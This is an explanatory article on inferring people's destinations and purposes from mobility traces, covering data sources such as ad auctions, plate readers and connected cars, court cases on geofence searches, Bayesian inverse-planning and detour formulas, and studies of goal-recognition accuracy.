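# Inferring People's Intentions from Their Movements: Methods, Uses and Governance

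## What it means to infer intent from movement data

Inferring intent from movement data means estimating a person's destination, purpose or plan from records of where that person has been. These records are called mobility traces, and each is a series of timed locations for one person, phone or vehicle. Navigation apps, transport planners, rescue teams, advertisers, police forces and sometimes stalkers use mobility traces. They can use much the same methods because a trace has the same form whoever holds it.

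### Four inferences from one weekday

In an invented but ordinary trace, a phone is on a residential street at 07:40 on a Tuesday, at an office park at 08:20, on a hospital campus at 12:50, back at the office park at 13:35, and at a road junction just north of it at 17:30. Someone with those five points might try to work out where the phone is going next, why its owner went to the hospital, whether the owner has done something wrong, and who the owner is.

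The next destination is the easiest to infer. The phone is heading towards the street where it started the day, and people mostly go home after work, so this person is probably going home. The estimate assumes that the person keeps to a routine, or at least takes a reasonably direct road, and it requires a map and a list of plausible destinations. Anyone with access to the trace can check the estimate by waiting for the next point.

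Purpose is harder to infer. A patient, a visitor, a courier or someone who likes the cafeteria could all make the lunchtime stop at the hospital, and their coordinates would be the same. Inferring the purpose means assuming that the position is accurate enough to identify the building, knowing what happens there, and assuming that the person came for the usual reason. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026), a survey of language models in mobility research, describes intent, personal preferences and situational constraints as factors that coordinates alone capture poorly. Later points in the trace don't settle the question, because the phone returns to the office whatever its owner was doing. Checking an inferred purpose therefore requires asking the owner or finding a record outside the trace.

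Suppose that someone stole drugs from the hospital pharmacy at 13:00. To go from knowing that the phone was there to suspecting its owner, an investigator needs a view about the owner's purpose (not a patient, not a visitor) and about how thieves move differently from everyone else. A single short visit fits a thief, but it also fits many patients' sons and daughters.

Naming the suspect adds two assumptions to those already made. The first is that the person who sleeps on the residential street also carried the phone at lunchtime, which may be wrong because people lend phones and share cars. The second is that an outside record, such as an address list or a subscriber account, links the right name to the device. Identification does not have to come last, because someone with the trace and an address list can try to name the person without considering the hospital. A few known places and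 times are often enough to single a person out.

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police used a geofence query, which requests data on all devices recorded inside a drawn area during a set period. Their query covered a circle with a 150-metre radius for one hour. According to Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, Google first returned data for 19 users without their names. Officers narrowed the list, looked at where the remaining phones had travelled over two hours, and narrowed it again. Google then supplied three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the aim of such a query as to "find out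 who was there and so who might have done it", which infers possible guilt from presence.

### Where the traces come from

A phone estimates its position by combining GPS satellite signals with signals from nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and phone masts. Google's Location History, the service in the Chatrie case, stored the results on the company's servers until July 2025, when Google moved them to users' devices. Many other apps also collect positions, and often the developer isn't the only one who receives them. Most apps contain software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of ready-made code from other companies that developers add to show advertisements or count users. On Android, an SDK automatically gets whatever location permission the user gave the app, as the digital-rights group EFF (2026) explains. For example, a speedometer app needs the driver's position to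 work, and the advertising code inside it receives that position without a separate request to the user.

EFF named four advertising SDKs (from InMobi, BidMachine, Verve and Huawei) that, according to their documentation, collect location by default once the app has permission. BidMachine replied that it cannot obtain a location unless the user has granted permission, and that app publishers are responsible for their consent screens. Verve replied that its Android code never uses GPS and blurs each position to a radius of at least 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). EFF found that Verve's published code matched its description of blurred, network-derived positions.

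Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes in *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) two ways a position can get from the SDK to a data broker, a company that buys, combines and sells personal data collected by others. The broker can get the data from whoever runs the code in the app, or it can collect it from real-time bidding, the auction that decides in less than a second which advertisement a person sees. When the app has a space to fill, its advertising code sends dozens or hundreds of firms a bid request containing the time, the app's name, details of the device, often a location, and the advertising ID, a resettable identifier that a phone gives to apps and advertisers. One firm wins and shows its advertisement, but EFF points out that the losers also receive the data, so a firm can join the auctions simply to collect it. A broker then links all the requests that share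 an advertising ID to form a mobility trace. Buyers include retailers and marketing firms, as well as government agencies, which get the data through search systems such as Webloc.

Location data from auctions vary greatly in quality. Google's *Geographical Targeting*, the company's guide for bidders, states that Google derives location only from the IP address (the number identifying an internet connection), never from GPS, and limits coordinates to 0.01 degrees, roughly a kilometre. But EFF recorded two Android apps sending precise coordinates to BidMachine. ExchangeWire's *Over-Reliance on the Bidstream Is Failing Retailers*, an advertising trade article, says that auction data exist only when an app shows an advertisement, whereas an SDK can record in the background at regular intervals. Citizen Lab adds that much of the traded location data is wrong, as the industry admits, but argues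 that this does not matter for surveillance of one target as long as the target's identifier is in the set. That goes a little too far, since the identifier helps only if the points attached to it are accurate. However, data too poor to describe a city may still be good enough to follow one phone.

Phone companies keep a separate record of which mast each phone connected to. This requires no app or location permission, only a phone that is switched on.

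Licence plate readers are cameras that record a vehicle's number plate with the place and time, so they trace cars rather than people. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement* (2026), cites an advocacy group's crowdsourced map showing more than 137,000 of them in the United States at the end of August 2026. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia describes 176 police cameras in 75 clusters across 66 square miles. Over four and a half months they photographed the two plaintiffs' cars about 475 and 325 times, though the two sides disagreed about whether those counts were too low or too high. On days with several sightings, consecutive ones were on average 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart. A trace this sparse can miss a visit to a clinic or a friend, because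 a driver can make the visit and still pass the next camera within 45 minutes. Repeated sightings make up for some of the missing information. As EFF notes, a plate that passes the same camera day after day suggests that the driver lives or works nearby.

Connected cars leave the densest traces of all while the engine is running. In its complaint *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM collected positions from about nine million vehicles, starting at ignition, with identifiers that linked the points into trips and the trips to a particular car. According to the complaint, GM's contracts required coordinates with six decimal places, equivalent to 4.5 inches. This is the precision of the recorded coordinates, not the accuracy of a car's receiver, but the data were still good enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital parking garage.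 The FTC has since finalized an order that bars GM from sharing certain consumer data with consumer reporting agencies and requires it to give drivers more choice. Some carmakers' phone apps also send outside firms a car's identification number together with its location or an email address, according to Smalley (2026) in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*. The carmakers answered that drivers opt in, and many said that their contracts forbid some recipients to use or sell the data independently.

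| Origin of the trace | Typical precision | Typical frequency | What is missing | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Location History | within about 20 m, sometimes the floor of a building | every 2 minutes or so, about 720 points a day | time when the phone is off or left behind | U.S. Supreme Court |
| App or SDK, precise permission | within about 50 m, sometimes 3 m | varies with the app; can run in the background | apps without permission | EFF |
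| App or SDK, approximate permission | an area of about 3 sq km | as above | the street and the building | EFF |
| Advertising auction | from precise coordinates to a whole city | only when an advertisement loads | most of the day, and length of stay | Citizen Lab, ExchangeWire |
| Phone masts | a sector of 0.3 to 10 sq km | about 101 points a day | the building, often the neighbourhood | U.S. Supreme Court |
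| Plate readers | the camera's own position | 2 to 3 full matches a day in Norfolk | everything between cameras, and who is driving | U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia |
| Connected car (GM, as alleged) | coordinates to six decimal places | every 3 seconds | all travel outside the car | FTC |

### Prior, posterior and base rate

Every method for filling those gaps starts from an assumption about what is likely. In the earlier example of the junction at 17:30, suppose that on past Tuesdays the phone's owner drove home from work 70% of the time, to a supermarket 20% and to a gym 10%. These figures are the priors, the probabilities before the new evidence. The car now turns left, which the owner does on one in ten trips home, eight in ten trips to the supermarket and one in ten trips to the gym. Multiplying each prior by the matching figure gives 0.07, 0.16 and 0.01, which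 add up to 0.24. Dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors, the probabilities after the evidence, which are 29% for home, 67% for the supermarket and 4% for the gym, so the supermarket is now the most likely destination.

The base rate is how common something is in the whole population under examination. It is the natural prior for a phone without a history, for example where drivers leaving the same office park generally go. For suspicion of a crime, the base rate is usually tiny. If 400 phones were on the hospital campus at one o'clock and the thief carried one of them, the prior for each phone is 1 in 400, and a hurried departure is only weak evidence for raising it.

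You also cannot tell from the calculation whether the list of destinations is complete. If the driver is going to the dentist and the dentist is not on the list, the three posteriors still add up to 100%.

### Dual use

A method or dataset is dual-use when it can serve both a beneficial and a harmful purpose with little or no change. In a 2020 court filing quoted in the FTC's complaint, a car-industry trade group to which GM belongs said that the data a navigation system uses to locate a crashed car could also, in the wrong hands, expose the owner's driving habits in great detail. The complaint also alleges that GM let its partners license the same location data for transport planning and for measuring the audience of outdoor advertising.

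Route guidance needs little more than the driver's next destination. Software with a few weeks of someone's commuting data can warn of a traffic jam before the driver has typed in an address. Transport planners need to know how many people travel between two districts at eight in the morning, and how many of them are going to work or school, because a new bus line will suit some trips better than others. They do not need to know who the travellers are. Epidemic modellers use similar counts. A common design divides a country into districts and lets infection pass between them according to how many people travel from one to the other, so the disease forecast includes a forecast of movement.

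Rescuers searching for a missing person know who they are looking for but not where that person is. ABC11's *Hiker, 83, found safe after going missing near Grand Canyon National Park* (2026) describes a man missing for nearly two days. Rescuers searched with helicopters and drones before a signal from his phone led them to him, cold and unable to walk. Civil Air Patrol, the volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, has a team that does this work, and its article *CAP’s cell phone forensics team reaches 1,000th ‘find’ milestone* credits the team with 1,000 people found and 656 lives saved. Norfolk's police have also found missing people with their plate readers.

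Assistive robots infer goals from movement on a much smaller scale. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot tries to infer the person's goal so that it can take over part of the motion. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of candidate goals, each with a starting weight, or prior. After each push of the joystick, the system multiplies each goal's weight by how likely that push would be if the person had that goal. This is the same calculation as in the left-turn example, and it has the same problem as in the dentist example. Earlier systems mostly fixed the list at the start. In this system, a language model proposes new candidates as the scene changes, and the robot hands back full control when the person's inputs fit none of them.

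*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses cases where a user cannot tell which object a robot arm is reaching for, such as when a tissue and a cup lie in the same direction. It proposes moving the arm in a way that shows the robot's guess, so that the user can correct it. A commuter whose movements are recorded in a broker's database cannot correct a guess in this way, because the commuter never sees it and may not know that anyone is making one.

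None of these uses requires estimating the likelihood of wrongdoing, and only the search for a missing person requires knowing the person's name. They differ from policing or stalking less in the data they use than in what someone infers from it and whether the person concerned would want that inference made.

### Kinds of evidence

Judging how well these methods work takes several kinds of evidence, and it is easy to use one where another is needed. Theory can establish whether a goal can be inferred from part of a route, and under what assumptions about how people choose routes. To test whether real travellers behave that way, researchers hide the end of recorded trips, run a method on the beginning and count how often its prediction is right. Such tests suit destinations. Testing inferences about purpose requires travellers who wrote down why they travelled, and reliable records of criminal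 intent are very hard to get.

Re-identification experiments measure how much outside knowledge is needed to link an anonymous movement trace to the person it describes. They show what someone could do with a dataset, which may differ greatly from what anyone actually does. Advertising trials compare people who received an offer because of their location with similar people who did not. A rise in sales shows that knowing the location was worth money to the advertiser, but sales can rise even if most guesses about individuals were wrong.

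The evidence about deployed systems is mainly contracts, manuals, audits and court filings. These documents show what a vendor sold and what an agency could search for, but they seldom include an error rate. Cases in which police stopped or investigated someone because of location data prove that a particular failure happens, and often show how. They cannot show how often it happens, because many such stops never reach a court or a newspaper. Statutes and judgments set out what agencies and companies may do with the data, but checking whether they comply requires the same documents and cases.

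## How inverse planning works out a goal from part of a route

In the left-turn example, the chance of a left turn on the way to the supermarket came from the driver's past trips. Often there are no such trips to count, because the driver is new to the data or has never crossed that junction. Inverse planning instead assumes that people act roughly efficiently. Someone driving to the supermarket will mostly take roads that lead there quickly, so taking a road that leads away from it is evidence that the supermarket is not the goal. This assumption and a map are enough to calculate how likely a stretch of driving would be for each possible goal. Bayes' rule then converts these likelihoods into the probability of each goal, given the driving.

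### From route costs to the detour formula

The calculation needs a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each, and a weight for every stretch of road. The weight can be minutes, miles, or a mixture that also counts tolls and awkward turns. Ordinary route-finding software can then find the route with the lowest total weight between any two points.

It would be a mistake to assume that drivers always take that route. A single wrong turn would then have a probability of zero whatever the goal, and there would be nothing left to compare. The usual planner in these models prefers cheap routes but sometimes takes dearer ones. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, built one that chooses its way step by step. The probability of a step falls exponentially as the expected cost of reaching the goal that way rises, and a number called β, the rationality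 parameter, sets how steeply it falls. For whole routes, the same idea gives

P(route | goal) = exp(−β × cost of route) / Z(start, goal)

Z(start, goal) is the sum of exp(−β × cost) over every route from the start to the goal, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If costs are in minutes and β is 0.5, a route that takes two minutes longer than another is 37% as likely. At β = 2, it is less than 2% as likely. A driver with a β of zero picks routes at random, and one with a very high β nearly always takes the lowest-cost route.

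Bayes' rule for goals is

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". As with the left turn, you multiply the two numbers for each goal and divide each product by the total. You still need P(path | goal) for a path that is just the beginning of a trip.

Suppose the car has driven from A to B. Every complete route that begins this way consists of the observed path plus some continuation from B to the goal. Adding up the probabilities of all these routes gives

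P(path | goal) = exp(−β × cost of path) × Z(B, goal) / Z(A, goal)

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer destinations from the ratio of these two sums. A common approximation keeps only the largest term in each sum, which belongs to the cheapest route. Z(B, goal) becomes exp(−β × best cost from B to the goal), Z(A, goal) becomes exp(−β × best cost from A to the goal), and the three exponentials combine into one:

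P(path | goal) ≈ exp(−β × detour)

detour = cost of path so far + best cost from B to goal − best cost from A to goal

The detour is how much longer the route to the goal is when it follows the observed path than when it is the best route from the start. A path that lies on the best route has a detour of zero and a likelihood of 1.

The detour formula can overstate the likelihood of a route. If ten equally quick roads lead from the office to the stadium and the car has taken one of them, the full sums over routes give that road a likelihood of about 1 in 10, while the detour formula gives 1. The approximation is most reliable when β is high and each goal has one clearly best route.

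The length of the path so far is part of the detour for every goal, so it cancels when you divide by the total. Two cars that leave the same office and reach the same junction therefore get the same posteriors, even if one drove straight there and the other went round a lake first. Masters and Sardina proved a result of this kind in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019) and gave a formula that uses only the starting point and the current location.

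### The supermarket, the stadium and the hospital

Suppose a car leaves an office park and reaches a junction, and the driver could be going to a supermarket, a stadium or a hospital. Based on where other drivers go at this hour, the priors are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Compared with the best route from the office, going through this junction takes six minutes longer for the supermarket, one minute longer for the stadium and no longer for the hospital.

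| | Supermarket | Stadium | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Detour | 6 min | 1 min | 0 min |
| Likelihood at β = 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.607 | 1 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.035 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| **Posterior at β = 0.5** | **14%** | **47%** | **39%** |
| Likelihood at β = 2 | 0.000006 | 0.135 | 1 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.000004 | 0.027 | 0.100 |
| **Posterior at β = 2** | **0.003%** | **21%** | **79%** |

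At β = 0.5 the stadium is the most likely goal, although the car is on the best road to the hospital. The stadium's prior is twice the hospital's, and a one-minute detour is too small to cancel that. The match calendar can therefore matter as much as the trace. On a day without a match, the stadium's prior might be 0.02 and the supermarket's 0.88. The hospital then becomes the most likely goal, at 64%, with the car on the same road.

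β matters just as much, and nothing in this trace reveals it. The supermarket leads when β is below about 0.25, the stadium leads from there up to about 0.69, and the hospital leads at anything higher. An analyst who picks β = 2 because it seems reasonable has picked the answer too, and the resulting 79% looks no less precise than a figure with evidence behind it.

Now suppose someone wants to know whether the driver is a patient, and 30% of the people who arrive at this hospital are patients. At β = 0.5, the probability that the driver is a patient is 0.39 × 0.30, or about 12%. At β = 2, it is about 24%. Even if the car turned into the hospital car park, leaving no doubt about the destination, the probability would rise only to 30%, because a nurse and a patient who leave the same office take the same road. Raising it further requires other evidence, such as the length of the stay or repeated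 visits, and some knowledge of how patients and staff differ in those respects.

### Summing over routes that nobody saw

So far the path from A to B has been fully visible, but a sparse trace may contain only a camera sighting at A and, after a long gap, another at B. The model then sums over every route the car could have taken in between, weighting each by exp(−β × cost). If one road between the cameras takes 10 minutes and the only other takes 12, then at β = 0.5 there is a 73% probability that the car took the quicker one.

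A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) works outwards from the goal, junction by junction. The weight of a road is exp(−β × its cost) times the weight of the junction it leads to, and the weight of a junction is the sum of the weights of the roads leaving it. A second pass does the same from the starting point. Combining the two passes gives the total weight of all the routes that use a particular road. Dividing that total by the weight of all routes to the goal shows how often a driver with that goal should use the road.

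In this model, sightings at A and B alone give the same posteriors for the destination as an unbroken record between them. The sum over routes from A to B is the same whatever the goal, so it cancels, just as the cost of the visible path did.

But this holds only if the car made a single trip to a single goal, and long gaps between sightings make that doubtful. The Norfolk sightings were on average about 45 minutes and three miles apart, and a three-mile drive normally takes much less time. The driver could have finished an errand and started another trip in that gap, in which case A is the wrong starting point for measuring the detour. The sum would have to include possible stops as well as possible roads. The weight of each stop would then depend mostly on the prior, because there are no observations in the gap to update it.

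### Learning costs from taxi drivers

Travel time is only a rough guide to which route a driver will choose. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites an earlier finding that only 35% of 2,517 routes driven by 102 people were the fastest according to a popular route planner. Ziebart and colleagues also showed 21 college students maps of familiar trips and asked which route they would take in six situations, such as the morning rush hour or after snow. For the trip the students knew best, no more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and only six kept to one route in all six situations. The researchers then tried four commercial mapping services on the same trip and got three different routes.

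In a model that counts only travel time, most of these choices look like carelessness. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates drivers' preferences from the routes they take. In one study that used this method, 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh carried GPS loggers for about three months and covered more than 100,000 miles. The researchers matched the GPS points to a map of over 300,000 road segments and described each trip with 22 numbers, such as miles on interstates, miles on single-lane roads and the number of hard left turns.

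The model has to reproduce the drivers' totals. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model's routes between the same starting points and destinations should have the same totals on average. Many models could meet this requirement, including one that avoids interstates on every trip but one and makes up the mileage by driving in circles. Ziebart and colleagues rule out such models with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most even way to spread probability over routes while matching the totals. The result is the exponential formula for routes given above, and the best argument for that formula is that it adds no preferences beyond those the totals require. The model has no separate β, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β.

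To test the learned costs, the researchers gave the model the start and destination of 7,403 trips that it had not trained on. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of the trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. A later version that also used the time of day and traffic reports reached 83% and 61% on these measures, but it trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the extra information may not explain all of the improvement. Learned costs therefore predicted taxi drivers' routes better than travel time alone, but the test didn't measure goal inference, because the model was given each trip's destination.

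The maximum-entropy model also avoids a bias in planners that choose step by step. If there are three equally good routes between two places and two of them begin on the same road, a step-by-step planner picks between the two first roads with equal probability, so one route gets 50% and the others 25% each. The maximum-entropy model compares complete routes and gives each a third. With the step-by-step planner, a route through a district with many junctions can look unlikely for a given goal merely because there are more turnings along it.

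### Mazes, aliens and human judgement

Cognitive scientists have also used inverse planning to explain how people read each other's movements. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), volunteers at MIT watched dots on a screen. The researchers described the dots as intelligent aliens that could not walk through walls.

In the first experiment, 16 volunteers watched clips of an alien crossing a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in its way, solid in some clips and with a gap in others. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. When the alien walked round a wall that had a gap, they thought it less likely to be heading for B, because the shorter route to B went through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same movement did not count against B. The volunteers were in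 effect judging whether the alien had made a detour, which depends on the routes it could have taken as well as the one it took.

Sixteen other volunteers saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier moment. In a third experiment, 23 volunteers watched an alien make several trips and predicted its route from a new starting point. The researchers compared the answers with three inverse-planning models and a simple rule that picks whichever goal the alien last moved towards. The table shows how closely each one correlated with the average human answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

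| Model of the alien | Current goal | Goal at an earlier moment | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Correlations of 0.95 and above are very high for psychology, but they are weaker evidence for the best model than they seem, because the simple rule reached 0.96 in the first experiment, almost level with the best model. The two give the same answer on most clips. The difference comes from a small group of clips in which the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. The best model also changed with the task. People allowed for changes of mind when judging a single path, and for regular stops when they had seen several.

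The best-fitting β also varied. In the first experiment it was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2 for the changing-goal model, with the same volunteers and the same clips. A model that cannot represent a change of mind has to treat the change as noise, which lowers β. Because β depends on what the rest of the model leaves out, an engineer cannot look it up and reuse it as a fact about people.

These correlations show that the model's estimates are similar to the volunteers' guesses, but both could be wrong about a real traveller.

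### Planners that make mistakes

A low β describes someone who knows the best route but often departs from it. Many human errors happen instead because the person has not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models these as errors in planning. Its simulated agent searches for a plan until it uses up a randomly drawn search budget, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again from wherever it has ended up. In one puzzle, the agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. It uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to the gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. An observer should still be able to tell which gem it wanted.

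To infer the goal, the observer has to sum over all the plans the agent might have had in mind and, if the observations are noisy, all the positions it might have been in. That sum is too large to calculate exactly, so the method keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a plan a few moves long. When a new observation arrives, the method gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it and less to the rest. From time to time it discards guesses with low weight and makes variations on those with high weight. It extends a plan only when the agent has moved past the end of it, which saves most of the computation. The guesses carry over from one observation to the next, so the method can update its estimate as the agent moves.

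In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs of the gem puzzle, six of which included mistakes, and judged the agent's goal as each run unfolded. The method's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard model with random slips. In one run, the agent picked up a key that suggested the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key. People's answers changed to the blue gem, and so did the new method's. The standard model's answer stayed yellow because it treated turning back as another slip. Eight people are too few to show much about human judgement in general, but the example is convincing because it shows why the two models give different answers.

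Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method when the model's assumptions about the agent were wrong. In a game where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the method ranked the right word first in 87% of runs after three quarters of the moves. This fell to 43% when the agent judged its distance from the goal much more crudely than the model assumed. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the agent's nearly random behaviour, which would have been hard for any method to interpret. Results were mixed when agents planned better than the model assumed. In the gem puzzle, the score rose from 73% to 90% with agents that judged distances through the maze more accurately, and to 80% with agents that always planned perfectly. In the word game, perfect planners lowered the score from 87% to 80%. On moves made by five people, the method scored 79% in the gem puzzle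 and 73% in the word game.

A person crossing a square can take any path, whereas a car is limited to roads. *Bayesian Inverse Motion Planning for Online Goal Inference in Continuous Domains* (2023), by Zhi-Xuan, Kondic and colleagues, covers this kind of continuous motion. Each movement has a penalty based on how smooth it is and how well it avoids obstacles, and the probability again falls exponentially as the penalty rises. The normalising sum Z can't be calculated exactly in open space, so the method estimates it by sampling. The researchers tested the method on 45 simulated paths through five scenes with three goals each. They compared it with an approximation based on the single lowest-penalty path to each goal, which is similar to the detour formula.

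After a fifth of the path, the cheapest-path approximation gave the true goal an average probability of 60%, against 53% for the sampling method. But the approximation was often very sure of the wrong goal at that stage. Its Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower, was 0.68, against 0.48 for the sampling method. By the halfway point the approximation also had the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.33. The approximation ignored noise in the observed positions too, so the cheapest-path shortcut may not be the only cause of its early overconfidence. The detour formula still deserves the most suspicion early in a trip, when predictions are most useful.

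### Habits that look like evidence

All the errors described so far are random to some degree. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, look at people who depart from the model in the same way every time. In their example, a woman might be walking to a grocery store in the northeast or to her workplace in the southeast. Going north then east to the store is as quick as going east then north, but she always goes north first because she likes the park. One day she sets off east. A recogniser that uses only distances rates the store and the workplace as equally likely, while someone who knew about the park would guess the workplace.

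Changing β does not help here because both detours are zero, which makes the likelihoods equal at any β. Her history does help. Suppose she starts east on one in twenty trips to the store and on half of her trips to work, and the two goals are equally likely beforehand. When she starts east, the probability that she is going to the store drops from 50% to about 9%.

GRAIL learns this kind of habit from examples. For each goal, it trains a separate model to imitate past trips there, then scores a new path by how closely each model would have reproduced it. The researchers rebuilt the park example on a small simulated grid with two goals and generated ten trips to each with a built-in preference. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time from the first 20% to 40% of a new trip. A recogniser that had learned efficient routes by trial and error did no better than guessing, scoring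 between about 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

This demonstration is clean but rather easy, because the researchers built the habit into the simulated agent, it never varied, and there were only two goals. When the agent took shortest paths instead and only the first 10% was visible, the efficiency-based recogniser was better at telling two goals apart, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 to 0.73. Efficiency is a good assumption about a stranger whose habits nobody knows, but it causes avoidable errors once a few trips to each destination are on record.

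To correct a wrong assumption about a person's tastes, the recogniser needs records of where she went before and the routes she took. Elhadad and colleagues name surveillance and manipulation among the risks of their method. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought that their system was nowhere near ready for active surveillance, but that governments, militaries and the security industry were highly likely to adopt mature versions of similar technology.

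Without a history, a recogniser can at least detect when its assumption is failing. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, propose a formula that measures how inefficient the agent seems and lowers the recogniser's confidence accordingly. It is meant for both confused agents and those who deliberately take a misleading route. The equivalent in the detour formula would be to reduce β when the car is far out of its way for every listed goal.

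### Several goals for one path, and goals missing from the list

If a school stands next to the hospital, every road to one also leads to the other. Any detour is the same for both goals, so the observed route is equally likely under either, and the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors. A better planner or more frequent location readings will not distinguish the two goals until the car turns into one of the entrances.

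Any behaviour fits infinitely many goals, as Baker and colleagues (2009) point out, because you can always add stops until the plan matches the observed path exactly. A commuter who goes two blocks out of the way might have wanted to pass the post office, or might have missed a turning. Bayesian inference handles this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a stop is worth adding only if it explains a good deal of the behaviour. A single trip rarely provides strong evidence for a stop, but repeated trips by the same person past the same corner do, especially if they start from different places.

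The same difficulty arises in inferring a driver's preferences. Ziebart and colleagues note that many sets of costs make the same routes optimal, including a set in which every road costs nothing. A driver who seems careless if costs are measured in minutes may be carefully avoiding left turns. It isn't always possible to tell from the routes alone which description is right, and the two can lead to different guesses about where the driver is going.

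All these models also choose from a list that someone has drawn up. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues made the list much longer. They showed 100 people scenes in which an agent stacked lettered blocks, and asked what word it was spelling. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left 145 to 807 candidates depending on the scene. Their model proposes a few words that complete the letters already in place, then drops those that would make the agent's moves irrational. If the agent has put "i" on "nk", the model may propose "pink". If the agent then puts a "t" on the unused "p", "pink" loses most of its weight, since someone spelling it would need that "p" free.

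On average, people gave the true word a probability of about 14%. An exact calculation over the whole dictionary gave it 15%, and the new model gave it between 15% and 18% while considering at most 50 words at a time. The model's guesses were also closer to people's than those of the exact calculation. A long list therefore need not make the computing impossible, but when the list is realistic, even an observer who makes no mistakes gives the true word a low probability on average. The model could still consider only dictionary words, so it could not have recognised a surname.

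A wrong goal can also get a high probability when the true goal is missing from the list, like the dentist in the left-turn example. Suppose that the driver from the office park is going to a dentist on the far side of town. Reaching the supermarket by way of the car's current position would now mean a detour of 20 minutes, the stadium 22 and the hospital 25. With the same priors and β = 0.5, the supermarket comes out at about 90%. Its likelihood is only exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, which should raise doubts about the answer, but dividing by the total hides how small it is. A careful system would check the likelihoods before dividing, much as the robot arm described earlier hands back control when no candidate goal fits the joystick. Adding an entry for "somewhere else" is difficult because someone has to decide how likely this path would be for a driver going there, and without a destination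 there is no best route from which to measure a detour.

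## How well models predict destinations and trip purposes

Researchers test predictions on real trips by hiding either the end of a journey or the person's next stop. In a next-stop test, the model receives a person's stops up to, say, two in the afternoon and predicts the next one.

If a model predicts a point on a map, its score is the distance between that point and the true destination. Researchers often report the median error; a median of 2 km means that half the predictions were more than 2 km off. If the model produces a ranked list of places, the score is top-1 accuracy (how often the true place comes first) or top-5 accuracy (how often it is among the first five). Top-5 accuracy suits an app that offers a driver several suggestions, but it overstates the performance of a system whose user will act on one answer.

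### The usual place at this hour

People spend most of their time in a few places, so a model can score well by learning little more than where someone lives and works. The baseline to beat is a rule that guesses the place where the person has most often been at that hour of the week. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) tested this rule on the phone-mast records of 45,000 people and found it was right about 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 90% at night, when most people are at home, and was lowest around lunchtime and between six and seven in the evening.

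That 70% score may be slightly too high. Song and colleagues seem to have used the same three months of data to identify each person's usual places and to score the rule, and for a typical person they had no location for about 70% of the hours. That leaves around four sightings for each hour of the week, and with so few, the most common place will match many of them by chance. Still, a model that scores 75% on data like these improves very little on a lookup table.

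### Half a car journey

*Predestination* (Krumm and Horvitz, 2006), a Microsoft study, tested an early destination predictor on 169 volunteer drivers, nearly all from the Seattle area. They drove with a GPS receiver on the dashboard for about two weeks and recorded 7,335 trips, which averaged 14 minutes. The researchers divided the region into 1,600 squares, each a kilometre across, and calculated the probability that a trip would end in each one.

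The prior came mainly from the driver's earlier destinations. It also gave some probability to nearby squares, because people's destinations cluster, and to the kinds of land where drivers in general end up, such as commercial districts rather than lakes. The likelihood was based on the assumption, also made in inverse planning, that people drive efficiently, and on national figures for how long car trips last. Because places the driver had never visited also got some probability, a new destination could be ranked most likely.

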